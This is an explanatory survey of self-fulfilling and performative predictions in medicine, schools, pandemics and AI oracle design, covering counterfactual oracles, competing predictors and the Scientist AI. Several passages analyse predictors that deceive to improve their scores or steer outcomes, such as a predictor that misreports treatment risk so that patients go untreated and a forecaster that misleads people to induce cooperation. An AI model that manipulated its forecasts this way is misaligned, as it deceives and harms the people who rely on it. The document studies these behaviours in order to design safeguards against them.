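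*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that acting on a prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death looks the same as one that treatment would have prevented.

### When a better score means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Doctors used to treat everyone or nobody, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off. The mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together. What this means for patients depends on whom doctors treat now and whom they treated before:

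| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the top row. If doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment wouldn't harm patients with either a good or a poor prognosis, AUC can't fall after deployment, however well or badly the model predicted outcomes for past patients. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without extreme treatment effects, and AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some of them.

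A useful model's AUC can also fall once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose that 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of an equally large low-risk group have heart attacks when nobody takes a preventive drug. Doctors then use a model to give the drug to the high-risk patients, which halves their risk. Both groups now have a heart attack rate of 20%, so the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.5. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it, and the rate among high-risk patients would rise back to 40%.

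Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that was calibrated on past patients and leads doctors to treat the two groups differently. It stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect how often the outcome occurs. This is because the same prediction has to match the outcome's frequency both before and after deployment, so that frequency can't have changed. They conclude that a model calibrated at both times is useless for choosing treatments.

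A loss of calibration isn't always a good sign, since the radiotherapy model lost its calibration by harming patients. The theorem also doesn't rule out harm from a retrained model. The model that predicts 20% survival is calibrated on current patients, but it wouldn't have been calibrated on earlier patients, 40% of whom survived.

A hospital that keeps the original predictions can use them as a record of how patients fared before. But survival may also have changed for other reasons, such as a new drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend cluster-randomized trials, in which randomly chosen caregivers use the model, others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that these trials provide the best evidence, but warn that they can take years and that the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

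Another remedy is a model that predicts each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. For fast-growing tumors, it would predict 40% with treatment and 20% without, so doctors would see the benefit they were withholding. Building such a model requires data from randomized trials, or confidence that treated and untreated patients don't differ in ways the data don't record.

### Learning what other forecasts would do

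A trial that compares using a model with using no model doesn't show what a different forecast would have caused. To find out, a developer has to estimate the response function, which may differ between people. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when data from a deployed model are enough to do this.

The main difficulty is that most models give the same prediction to everyone with the same features. If every patient with a fast-growing tumor gets a prediction of 20%, the data can't separate the effect of the tumor from the effect of the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effects can be separated:

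- **Random variation.** If people with the same features receive different predictions at random, differences in their outcomes show what the predictions did.
- **Cut-offs.** People just above and just below the cut-off for a "high risk" label are nearly alike. If their outcomes differ sharply, the label is the likely cause.
- **A complicated predictor.** Suppose the outcome is 0.3x + 0.5p. If the model predicts p = x, the outcome is 0.8x, and x or the prediction could be responsible for all of it. If the model predicts p = x + x², the outcome is 0.8x + 0.5x². If x alone can only have a straight-line effect, the x² part must come from the prediction.

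The methods based on cut-offs and complicated predictors assume that the effects of the features and the prediction add up. All three methods need a record of the prediction each person received, which standard datasets rarely include. In tests on partly simulated census data, each method forecast outcomes under a new predictor about as well as if data from that predictor had been available. When none of the three conditions held, using the recorded predictions gave worse forecasts than ignoring them.

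*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout sorts students accurately. About 97% of those it labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labeled high-risk. By comparing students near the cut-offs between risk labels, the study estimated that a higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the labels may not have helped at all.

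The system's accuracy doesn't show whether it helped students. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an effective warning should turn out to be wrong, because the students it identifies get help and graduate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that there was no systematic record of what schools did in response to the scores. It is therefore hard to know whether staff ignored the labels or had nothing useful to offer.

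Doctors' decisions also vary, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that large datasets may let researchers find patients whose doctors had no AI prediction, or treated them despite a prediction of a poor outcome. Comparing them with other patients could mislead, though, because doctors who ignore such a prediction may have seen a reason for hope that the model did not include.

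The forecasts also have to vary widely enough. Suppose the developer of Heitzig's system normally announces 10% but tries 5% and 15% on some founders at random. About 7.5% of startups succeed after the lower forecast and 12.5% after the higher one, so the success rate changes by half as much as the forecast. If the developer assumes this pattern continues up to a forecast of 90%, they would expect a success rate of about 50% and wrongly conclude that a 90% forecast couldn't come true. The guarantee that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give for random variation covers only predictions that the earlier model had some chance of making.

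If the developer told 20 randomly chosen founders that they had a 90% chance of success, about 18 of them would succeed. But the developer would have no evidence for that forecast when announcing it, and in some fields developers can't run such experiments. For example, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that random credit predictions would mean random interest rates, which lending regulations prevent.

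Their method also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. That assumption fails in the collective risk dilemma, so showing a different forecast to one person would reveal little about what would happen if the whole group read it. Researchers would have to vary the forecast between groups, or over time for a whole group at once, as in the bank-run experiments.

### How far a predictor can move people

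*Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how much influence a firm has through its predictions. An investigator chooses an outcome to measure and a set of actions that the firm could take, such as publishing a different forecast or changing a ranking. For each action, the investigator averages over everyone affected how far their outcome would move from where it is now. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

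P = max over actions f of the average of |z_f(u) − z(u)|,

where z(u) is person u's current outcome and z_f(u) is what it would be under action f.

If the outcome is a startup's chance of success and the founder currently hears a forecast of 10%, announcing 100% would raise that chance from 10% to 95%, so the system's performative power is 85 percentage points. The newspaper that forecasts a 37.5% chance of a sell-out has a performative power of only 12.5 points, because its most influential forecast, 100%, would raise the chance from 37.5% to 50%.

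A limit on how far a forecast can move the outcome would rule out other accurate forecasts far from the current one, because two forecasts that would each come true are exactly as far apart as the outcomes they produce. If no forecast could move the outcome by more than 5 points, any other forecast that would come true must be within 5 points of the current accurate one.

Measurements usually give only a lower limit on a firm's power, because researchers can't test every action the firm could take. In one study of search advertising, moving an ad from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner combine experimental results with assumptions about web traffic to estimate that a search engine could influence about 30% of the visits to a competitor's shopping site by ranking it lower. Such results can show that a firm has a lot of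 power, but a small measured effect may only mean that researchers haven't tested the change that would affect people most. The measure also treats a change for the worse the same as an equally large change for the better.

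## Should a forecaster weigh welfare as well as accuracy?

A forecaster can take welfare into account in two ways. If several forecasts would each come true, the forecaster can choose the one that leaves people best off without giving up any accuracy. The forecaster can also publish a forecast that won't come true, to prompt a reaction that will benefit people, but this misinforms them.

Ann, Ben and Cara illustrate each case. When all three depend on each other, forecasting that two of them will cooperate is as accurate as forecasting that nobody will, so the forecaster can choose the first. When they stand in a line and each group needs two thirds of its members, the forecaster can get all three to cooperate only by misleading Ben about one of his neighbors.

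Góis and colleagues consider it unethical to deliberately publish a wrong prediction, but they think a forecaster cannot avoid choosing among correct ones. A forecaster who ignores welfare still has to publish something, so the outcome then depends on where the retraining starts or on a quirk of the scoring rule. Neither is a better basis for the choice than the interests of the people affected.

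Even an accurate forecast can mislead people about why it came true. Ortmann (2025) argues in *Performative Paternalism* that presenting a self-fulfilling prophecy as inevitable is deceitful. By that standard, an AI system that tells Heitzig's founder she has a 90% chance of success should add that the forecast itself affects her chances. Hearing this might change how she and her investors react, and therefore which forecasts would come true.

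### Mitigation and appraisal

Philosophers of science have debated these choices mainly in connection with pandemic models. On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected that demand for critical care beds in Britain would far exceed supply, even with the measures then in place. The government changed its strategy at once and adopted almost all of the team's recommendations within days. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue that the model influenced scientific advisers, ministers and perhaps the public directly. Such reactions can keep infections well below a model's worst projections, which then look too pessimistic.

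Donal Khosrowi, who co-wrote that paper, later distinguished two responses. On the mitigation view, a modeler should seek stable, accurate predictions by building people's reactions into the model. On the appraisal view, a model's evaluation should include its effects on the world.

The best argument for mitigation is that people need to know what will happen so they can make their own decisions, and that modelers have no special authority to decide what society should want. According to Ortmann, Khosrowi replies that a modeler who puts accuracy first is also choosing an outcome.

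A simple example shows why. Suppose 40% of a town would catch an illness if nobody changed their behavior, and each point on the published forecast lowers that share by 0.6 points:

R(p) = 0.4 − 0.6p.

The only accurate forecast is 25%. A forecast of 40% would frighten people into more caution, and only 16% would fall ill. A modeler who insists on accuracy accepts nine more cases per hundred people in return for fewer restrictions on their lives. That may be the right choice, but justifying it takes more than the forecast's accuracy.

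Mitigation gives a definite answer when the outcome falls as the forecast rises, because only one forecast can then be accurate. But in a bank run, where fear of withdrawals causes more withdrawals, a modeler who accounts for people's reactions may find several accurate forecasts. The mitigation view gives no basis for choosing which of them to publish.

The case for judging forecasts partly by their effects rests on an analogy with medicine. If a doctor tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits, and the patient changes them and survives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. Van Basshuysen and colleagues conclude that we should judge pandemic models partly by how they benefited us, much as van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to judge prediction models by what happens to patients.

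They add that effects may count only when people look back on a model, not when modelers build, select or deploy one: "there should be no wishful modelling." In *Austinian model evaluation* (van Basshuysen, 2023), one of them goes further and argues that we can also judge a model by whether its user achieved the intended purpose.

The main objection to weighing welfare is that it lets modelers build their own values into a forecast without saying so. According to Ortmann, the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard hold that changing people's behavior is never a legitimate purpose for a model. Reasonable people disagreed about whether pandemic restrictions did more good than harm, and a modeler who designs a model to alarm the public prejudges that question while claiming only to follow the science.

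Winsberg and Harvard want scientists to offer projections instead: statements of what would happen under given conditions. In the town, a modeler could announce that 40% would fall ill if nobody changed their behavior. That statement is true whatever people do. If they react to it as strongly as to a plain forecast of 40%, infections fall to 16% and nobody has been misinformed. The doctor's warning works the same way, so it supports honest projections better than inaccurate forecasts.

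But projections have limits. Góis and colleagues warn that people may mistake a projection of what would happen without the forecast for a prediction of what will happen, and that a long list of scenarios may be too complicated to hold their attention. Ortmann gives the example of an economist who says that a bank will fail if 10% of customers withdraw their money. No single customer controls whether that happens, and the announcement may make customers so nervous that withdrawals by 5% are enough to start a run. A projection is most useful to a reader who can decide whether its condition holds, as the doctor's patient can.

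### Can a modeler avoid choosing?

Ortmann also criticizes the rule that a forecast's effects should count only in hindsight. Under this rule, a modeler who expects a forecast to cause harm would have to ignore that harm until it happened, which is itself a decision about other people's welfare.

Ortmann's example is a model of climate negotiations in which every country gains by continuing to emit, whatever the others do. If governments believe the model, they may stop trying to cooperate and so make its prediction come true. Researchers who notice this can keep using the model, publish nothing or switch to another model, and any of these choices can affect what governments do. Ortmann concludes that some paternalism (deciding for other people's good without their consent) is justified for researchers in such cases.

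The argument shows that researchers can't avoid some influence, but not that they may mislead people or should decide alone. Ortmann sets aside the option of telling readers about this influence, partly because a short summary for policymakers may have no room for it. Yet one sentence would often be enough to say that a forecast could help bring about what it predicts. The argument is most convincing when several forecasts would come true, because researchers can then choose a better outcome without saying anything false.

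### What a misleading forecast does to trust

A forecaster who misleads people may lose the influence that made it worthwhile. In the full version of the collective risk dilemma, where people weigh the forecast against a private guess, Góis and colleagues define trust, t, as the probability that a person assigns to the forecast being the right guide to their neighbors' behavior. After each round, it becomes

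tF / (tF + (1 − t)H),

where F is the probability that the forecast gave to what the neighbors actually did, and H is the probability that the private guess gave to it. Trust rises if the forecast did better than the guess and falls if it did worse.

Góis and colleagues study a forecaster who wants as many groups as possible to succeed. They use the line of Ann, Ben and Cara, with a threshold of two thirds. Cooperating costs 0.3 of an endowment of 1, and the risk is 0.5. Everyone starts with trust of 0.5 and privately believes each neighbor is 80% likely to cooperate.

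Ben will cooperate only if he thinks there is more than a 60% chance that exactly one of his neighbors will, and his private guess is 32%. To persuade him, the forecaster announces that Cara is certain to cooperate and Ann is unlikely to. The forecast also says that Ben will cooperate, which leads Ann and Cara to cooperate too. Ben then sees that the forecast was badly wrong about Ann, and trusts the forecaster less. Once his trust is below about 0.41, no forecast can persuade him to cooperate. The forecaster then restores his trust by correctly announcing that nobody will cooperate.

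The formulas give these results for the first six rounds:

| Round | Ben's trust before | Announced chance that Ann cooperates | People who cooperate | Ben's trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 12% | 3 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0% | 0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 34% | 3 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 29% | 3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 15% | 3 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0% | 0 | 0.87 |

The total expected payoff is 2.1 when all three cooperate and 1.5 when nobody does, so it averages 1.9 over these rounds. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would announce in every round that nobody will cooperate. Trust would approach 100%, and the total expected payoff would stay at 1.5.

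Misleading Ben therefore makes the group better off on average. But the forecaster is accurate in rounds 2 and 6 only so that Ben will believe the next false forecast, and this requires the group to fail in those rounds. Ben's trust also recovers implausibly fast. He expected both neighbors to cooperate and thought there was only a 4% chance that neither would, so one correct forecast of failure raises his trust a lot. He never considers that the forecaster may be trying to influence him, whereas a real person who noticed the pattern would probably stop listening.

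The best strategy also depends on the forecaster's patience. The strategy in the table is best if the forecaster values success in each round 40% to 50% as much as success in the round before. If that figure is below 25%, the forecaster accepts a partial success while trust recovers more slowly. In this partial success, Ann and Cara cooperate, Ben doesn't, and only Ben's group reaches its threshold. A very patient forecaster may restore trust before it runs out.

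### The trade-off in a larger group

In their simulations with 20 people, Góis and colleagues also trained neural networks for welfare instead of accuracy. When at least half of each group had to cooperate, these networks produced more cooperation than the ones trained for accuracy, but their forecasts were less accurate.

The researchers trained on both goals together and so traced a frontier, the set of results where neither accuracy nor welfare can improve without the other getting worse. The frontier shows how much accuracy a forecaster would have to give up for a given gain in welfare, but not whether the gain is worth it.

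One kind of network could not promote cooperation because it gave the same forecast to any two people in equivalent positions, and success may require one of them to cooperate and the other not to. This limitation did not appear when the researchers trained the network for accuracy. A forecaster who aims at welfare may therefore have to decide which of two similar people bears the burden.

Even a forecaster willing to mislead everyone cannot bring about some outcomes. Suppose Dan has three friends, each of whom has one other friend, and a group, made up of a person and their friends, succeeds only if three quarters of its members cooperate. After rounding up, every group can succeed only if all seven people cooperate. Dan will cooperate only if he reads that exactly two of his friends will. But the third friend's other friend reads the same forecast, expects the third friend not to cooperate,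 and so does not cooperate either.

The main limit of this research is that the forecaster already knows how people decide. The training program uses the formulas for people's choices and payoffs to calculate how each change in the forecast would change what they do. It needs these formulas because the forecast affects welfare only through people's actions. Ordinary training treats those actions as fixed, so it would calculate that changing the forecast has no effect on welfare.

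Outside a simulation, the forecaster would have to estimate people's reactions and could get them wrong. For example, when Ann, Ben and Cara all depend on each other, a well-meant forecast that all three will cooperate leads nobody to cooperate. A forecaster who gives up accuracy because of a poor estimate can leave people misinformed and worse off.

### One predictor for many objectives

A developer who trains a model for one mixture of accuracy and welfare has to choose the mixture in advance. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) proposes a way to postpone that choice by training a performative omnipredictor, a single model from which users with different objectives can each work out a nearly optimal decision. The model estimates how likely an outcome is for each person under every prediction or decision that person could receive.

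The objectives can conflict. Suppose a school can send students either of two messages. The first gives one type of student an 80% chance of graduating and the other type a 20% chance, and the second reverses these chances. A user could use an omnipredictor to choose which message to send each type of student, and it would work equally well whether the user wanted them to graduate or to fail.

A simpler model can miss this completely. If the school sends the messages at random and the two types are equally common, half of each type graduate, and so do half of those who get each message. A model that considers type and message separately would predict 50% for everyone. Kim and Perdomo's method avoids this without having to learn the exact response function:

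1. It starts with a rough model of how outcomes depend on people and decisions.
2. For each objective, it checks whether the model correctly estimates the average loss of every decision rule in a chosen set.
3. It makes the same check for the rule that the model itself recommends.
4. If an estimate is too far off, it corrects the model and checks again.

Once the model passes, the rule it recommends for an objective is close to the best in the set, because that rule has the lowest estimated loss and the model's estimates are nearly right for every rule. The number of corrections needed is at most proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

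The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Outcomes are yes or no, and the objectives and the set of rival rules are specified before training. A prediction may change a person's outcome, but not their features or who is in the population. The outcome depends only on that person's features and prediction, which rules out treating Ann, Ben and Cara as separate cases. The learning algorithm also needs data from an experiment that assigned decisions at random. Kim and Perdomo don't need to assume that people's reactions are weak or follow a simple formula.

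Even then, an omnipredictor doesn't directly find the best of several accurate forecasts. Each objective has to be a loss calculated one case at a time, and no one can tell from a single case whether a probability was accurate. If a startup succeeds after a forecast of 90%, the loss is the same whether 90% or 50% of such startups succeed. A user who asks only for as many successes as possible would announce 100% to Heitzig's founder rather than the accurate 90%.

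### Disagreement about the better outcome

Ann, Ben and Cara would all rather read that two of them will cooperate than that nobody will, but each would prefer to be the one who doesn't cooperate. A forecaster who adds up payoffs can compare outcomes that favor different people, but only by assuming that one person's gain makes up for another's loss.

LSE's *How models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021) argues that judgments about which outcomes are desirable should be considered only after a model has been designed, because people disagree about them. This approach helps people decide whether to keep using a model, but it doesn't help a forecaster who must choose which of two accurate forecasts to publish.

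Khosrowi proposes a principle of orthogonality, under which modelers should make the same choices even if they changed their minds about which outcome is desirable. This would stop them from favoring the outcome they prefer. But always publishing the lowest accurate forecast and tossing a coin would both satisfy the principle, so it doesn't determine which forecast to publish. That requires a further rule that fixes the choice in advance or a decision by someone else.

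Ortmann points to cases where people have authorized an expert to influence the outcome. Patients consent to a doctor's advice, and governments commission economists to design auctions to produce particular results. A forecaster with a similar open mandate could choose between accurate forecasts without imposing private values on anyone. People who lose from the choice would at least know whom to hold responsible.

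### A forecaster with interests of its own

The discussion so far has assumed a well-meaning forecaster, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a platform can also use its predictions to push consumption toward its own objectives. Góis and colleagues mention recommendation systems that keep users engaged by making them more anxious.

Requiring forecasts to be accurate protects people from a forecaster who would profit from a bad outcome only if few forecasts would come true. The newspaper that predicts sell-outs could produce any chance of a sell-out from 30% to 50% if it could publish anything, but only 37.5% if it had to be accurate. But a forecaster who would profit from the failure of Heitzig's startup could announce a 10% chance of success and be right. Publishing a false forecast would help this forecaster only a little more, by lowering that chance to 5%.

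*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* warns against treating self-fulfilling predictions as faultless just because they are true. But if forecasters may also give up accuracy for welfare, a dishonest one can defend a false forecast by claiming it was for people's own good. Outsiders would then have to judge both the motive and the likely effect, whereas they can check accuracy against what happened.

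In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) discuss software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and may itself make them more likely to do so. They want developers and users to explain how such a tool affects the setting where it is used. For the startup, an adequate explanation would include the fact that a forecast of 90% would also have come true.

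## Can the choice between accurate forecasts be taken away from the predictor?

Heitzig worries that if a predictor has to pick between forecasts that would each come true, it could learn to use that choice to influence events. Some researchers would prevent this by asking a question with only one correct answer. Heitzig would instead let the predictor answer with a set of probabilities. Another design gives the choice to a separate program.

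### What would happen if nobody read the answer?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. With a small probability, the system hides this answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
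3. After an erasure, an automatic checker waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle scores zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can therefore earn points only when its answer has influenced nobody. Its best answer is the average outcome after an erasure, which doesn't depend on what it writes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to show that what people do after reading the answer has no effect on the score, so the oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling prophecy.

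In Heitzig's startup example, the counterfactual answer is 40%, the chance of success when the founder gets no informative answer. But once she and her investors read "40%", the chance falls to 31%. Heitzig objects that the answer then describes the wrong world. People consult an oracle to act on its answer, so they need to know what will happen after they read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows the same problem. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, these profits would range from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6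 was published. The only accurate public forecast for that company was 10.5, so the design made the forecast less accurate even though there was no choice between accurate forecasts to remove.

A counterfactual answer is more useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be self-negating. Like the projections that Winsberg and Harvard recommend, a counterfactual warning remains true even if people take precautions.

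The method also limits what people can ask. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if the system hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions provide only about 100 observations. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they have to give the treatment even when the answer is erased, or the checker will have nothing to compare it with. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. Real answers no longer have to be hidden, but they depend on how well that model describes a situation that never occurs.

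Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read the oracle's answer but limits it to a short list of safe answers. They recommend it for questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. The startup question is not one of these. If the list contained only "10%" and "90%", either answer would come true.

### What would happen after each possible action?

A forecast affects events through what people do after reading it. A conditional question specifies their action in advance. For example, we can ask the predictor how likely the startup is to succeed if an investor backs it, and how likely if the investor doesn't. If the description of each action covers everything people might do in response to the forecast, each question has only one correct answer.

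The predictor can still influence which action people choose, as in the earlier example of an investor with two companies. In a medical example from Hudson, a hospital gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is accurate for these patients, because any forecast up to 70% leads to a death rate of 90% and any higher one leads to a death rate of 20%. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best score, but it leaves these patients without the extra care.

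Suppose the hospital instead asks for the risk with and without extra care, and then chooses the option with the lower risk. A predictor that wants the best score still has a reason to lie:

| | Honest predictor | Manipulative predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk without extra care | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted risk with extra care | 20% | 95% |
| What the hospital does | gives extra care | gives no extra care |
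| Patients who die | 20% | 90% |
| Expected squared loss | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The hospital never discovers that the 95% figure was false, because no patient gets the extra care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single predictor. A decision-maker can get honest answers by choosing at random, with some chance of taking each action, but this hospital would then sometimes have to withhold care it knows is effective.

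Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and score each one against the other. With squared loss, predictor A's score is B's loss minus A's loss. The part of the loss that comes from the outcome's own uncertainty is the same for both predictors, so it cancels. If q is the true risk under the action taken, A's expected score is

(B's forecast − q)² − (A's forecast − q)².

A can therefore gain only by being closer to the truth than B. Making the outcome more predictable would improve both predictors' accuracy equally, so neither would gain.

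Suppose both predictors give the manipulative answers above, and the hospital uses the more hopeful prediction for each action. Both predictors then score zero. If A switches to the honest figure of 20% for extra care, the hospital provides that care, and A gains about 0.56 points while B loses the same amount. The false answers are therefore not an equilibrium between the predictors.

Hudson proves that honest reporting by all predictors is always an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and gets honest predictions about it. No other kind of scoring rule that treats outcomes alike achieves this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. Predictions about the actions not taken can still be wrong. If the decision-maker chooses at random between several acceptable actions, competition can also make the predictions for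 all of them honest, without any risk of taking an unacceptable one.

The decision-maker has to describe the possible actions in detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the predictor can still influence what they order. The list may therefore be very long, but the decision-maker can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half would lead to the better choice. With a million actions, this takes about 20 comparisons.

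Hudson tested competition in the artificial setting where a neural network had learned to steer a simulated user toward predictable actions. When the network competed against a copy of itself from the start, its predictions for all eight actions became more accurate and the user's payoff kept rising. Competition could also undo manipulation the network had already learned. It did this faster than removing the credit for influence when the two competing predictions differed slightly, but not when they were identical.

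The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose that B knows nothing about medicine and always answers 50%, and that the hospital averages the two predictions. B's expected loss is then 0.25 whatever happens. A scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 by being honest and 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 by giving the manipulative answers, so A again scores higher by lying.

Conditional questions also require someone who can choose the action. No single depositor decides how many people withdraw from a bank, so a bank-run forecast may have to be a single public number. Competition can make that number accurate, but it doesn't determine which accurate number the predictor publishes. Suppose A publishes a forecast p, and B sees it and then privately predicts the outcome. B's best answer is R(p), so A's expected score is −(p − R(p))². In the startup example, A scores zero with 10%, 80% or 90%,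 and less with any other forecast. Competition removes the reward for extreme, inaccurate forecasts, but A can still choose any of the three accurate ones.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines. We then need to know how people react to sets. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the predictor reports the set C. If C contains a single number p, f(C) is R(p). If C is empty, the founder learns nothing, and f(C) is the baseline of 0.4.

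A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

If a set is strongly self-consistent, announcing any part of it leads to a chance that is also in the set, and every number in the set arises this way. The parts include the whole set, so the set contains the chance that results from announcing all of it. They also include the empty set, so the set always contains the baseline. A forecast of 90% alone is self-consistent but not strongly self-consistent, because it leaves out the baseline of 40%.

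There is always a smallest strongly self-consistent set. Write F(C) for all the chances that can result from announcing some part of C. Enlarging C adds more parts, so F(C) can only gain members. The proof then has four steps:

1. Consider every set C that contains F(C). There is at least one, the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1.
2. Let L be the set of numbers that all these sets have in common. L is inside each such C, so F(L) is inside F(C), and therefore inside C. Since this is true for every such C, F(L) is inside L.
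3. Applying F again shows that F(F(L)) is inside F(L). F(L) is therefore one of the sets in step 1, so L is inside F(L).
4. L and F(L) contain each other, so they are equal, and L is strongly self-consistent.

Any other strongly self-consistent set is also one of the sets in step 1, so it contains L. L is the least fixed point of F. The general result is the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which, unlike the 1954 theorem, doesn't require people's response to be continuous. If people ignore the forecast, L contains only the ordinary probability.

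### The set for the startup

Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the midpoint m of the announced range, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls the chance of success back toward 40%. If w is the width of the range,

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)R(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The system can build the smallest set in rounds. It starts with the empty set, which leads to 0.40. Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31, so the set becomes {0.31, 0.40}. In the next round, announcing 0.31 alone leads to 0.23 and announcing both 0.31 and 0.40 leads to 0.27, so the set has four members. If the system continues and adds the values that the results approach, it ends up with every number from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated numbers above that, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40.

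This answer contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The baseline of 0.4 is in the lower basin of attraction, so the rounds never cross the boundary at 0.8. Heitzig therefore also describes an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every accurate single forecast. For the startup, this set is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

The formula also gives the founder's chance of success after each answer:

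| What the founder is told | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 40% |
| 40%, the counterfactual answer | 31% |
| The smallest set | 22% |
| The even-handed set, 10% to 90% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% |

Each set contains the chance of success that results when the founder hears it, so both are correct in Heitzig's sense. But the even-handed set is so wide that the founder learns very little from it, and the smallest set makes her less likely to succeed than if she had never asked.

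### Does any choice remain?

A set with gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a system that can only answer with intervals. Heitzig proves that the smallest answer then runs from the baseline to the accurate forecast that repeated correction would reach from there, provided two conditions hold. The response R must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, and announcing an interval must never lead to a chance outside the range of chances that its individual numbers would lead to.

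Suppose the founder reacts only to the midpoint of an interval, which satisfies the second condition. From a baseline of 40%, the interval expands to 31–40%, then 23–40%, and finally 10–40%. Heitzig's own formula breaks the second condition because a wide range pulls the chance toward 40%. The smallest interval with that formula is also 10–40%.

The predictor no longer has a choice, because its designers fixed the rule before anyone asked a question. Unlike the exponential scoring rule described earlier, this rule also treats success and failure alike. If the founder asked for the chance of failure instead, the system would give the equivalent answer, 60–90%.

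But the designers still have to choose the rule, and their choice affects people. Heitzig calls the choice between the smallest set and the even-handed one a real modeling decision. For the founder, it determines whether the chance of success is 22% or 41%. The designers also decide which kinds of sets the system may report, such as intervals or sets with gaps.

The baseline can matter even more. If the founder reacts only to the midpoint, a baseline of 79% gives the interval 10–79%, and she then has a 35% chance of success. A baseline of 81% gives 81–90%, and her chance is 86%. The baseline is in principle a fact about what happens when she learns nothing, but someone has to decide whether "learning nothing" means that she never asked or that the system refused to answer, and then estimate the result. Near 80%, a small error in that estimate would produce a very different interval.

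The system also needs estimates of how people would react to many sets that it never announces, but it observes an outcome only for the set it announces. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the other reactions.

### Giving the choice to a separate program

The Scientist AI, a design from the research organization LawZero, takes the choice between accurate forecasts away from the predictor and openly gives it to someone else. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as an intelligent system with limited goals and limited means of acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system's two main components would work together.

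The Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data, and its training never rewards it for what its published answers cause. It also answers questions about its own influence, such as how likely the startup would be to succeed if the system announced 90%. Each question specifies the announcement, so it has one correct answer. Together, the answers give the response function R.

The Scaffold is ordinary program code that decides what to publish. It looks for a self-consistent forecast. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues list several acceptable rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

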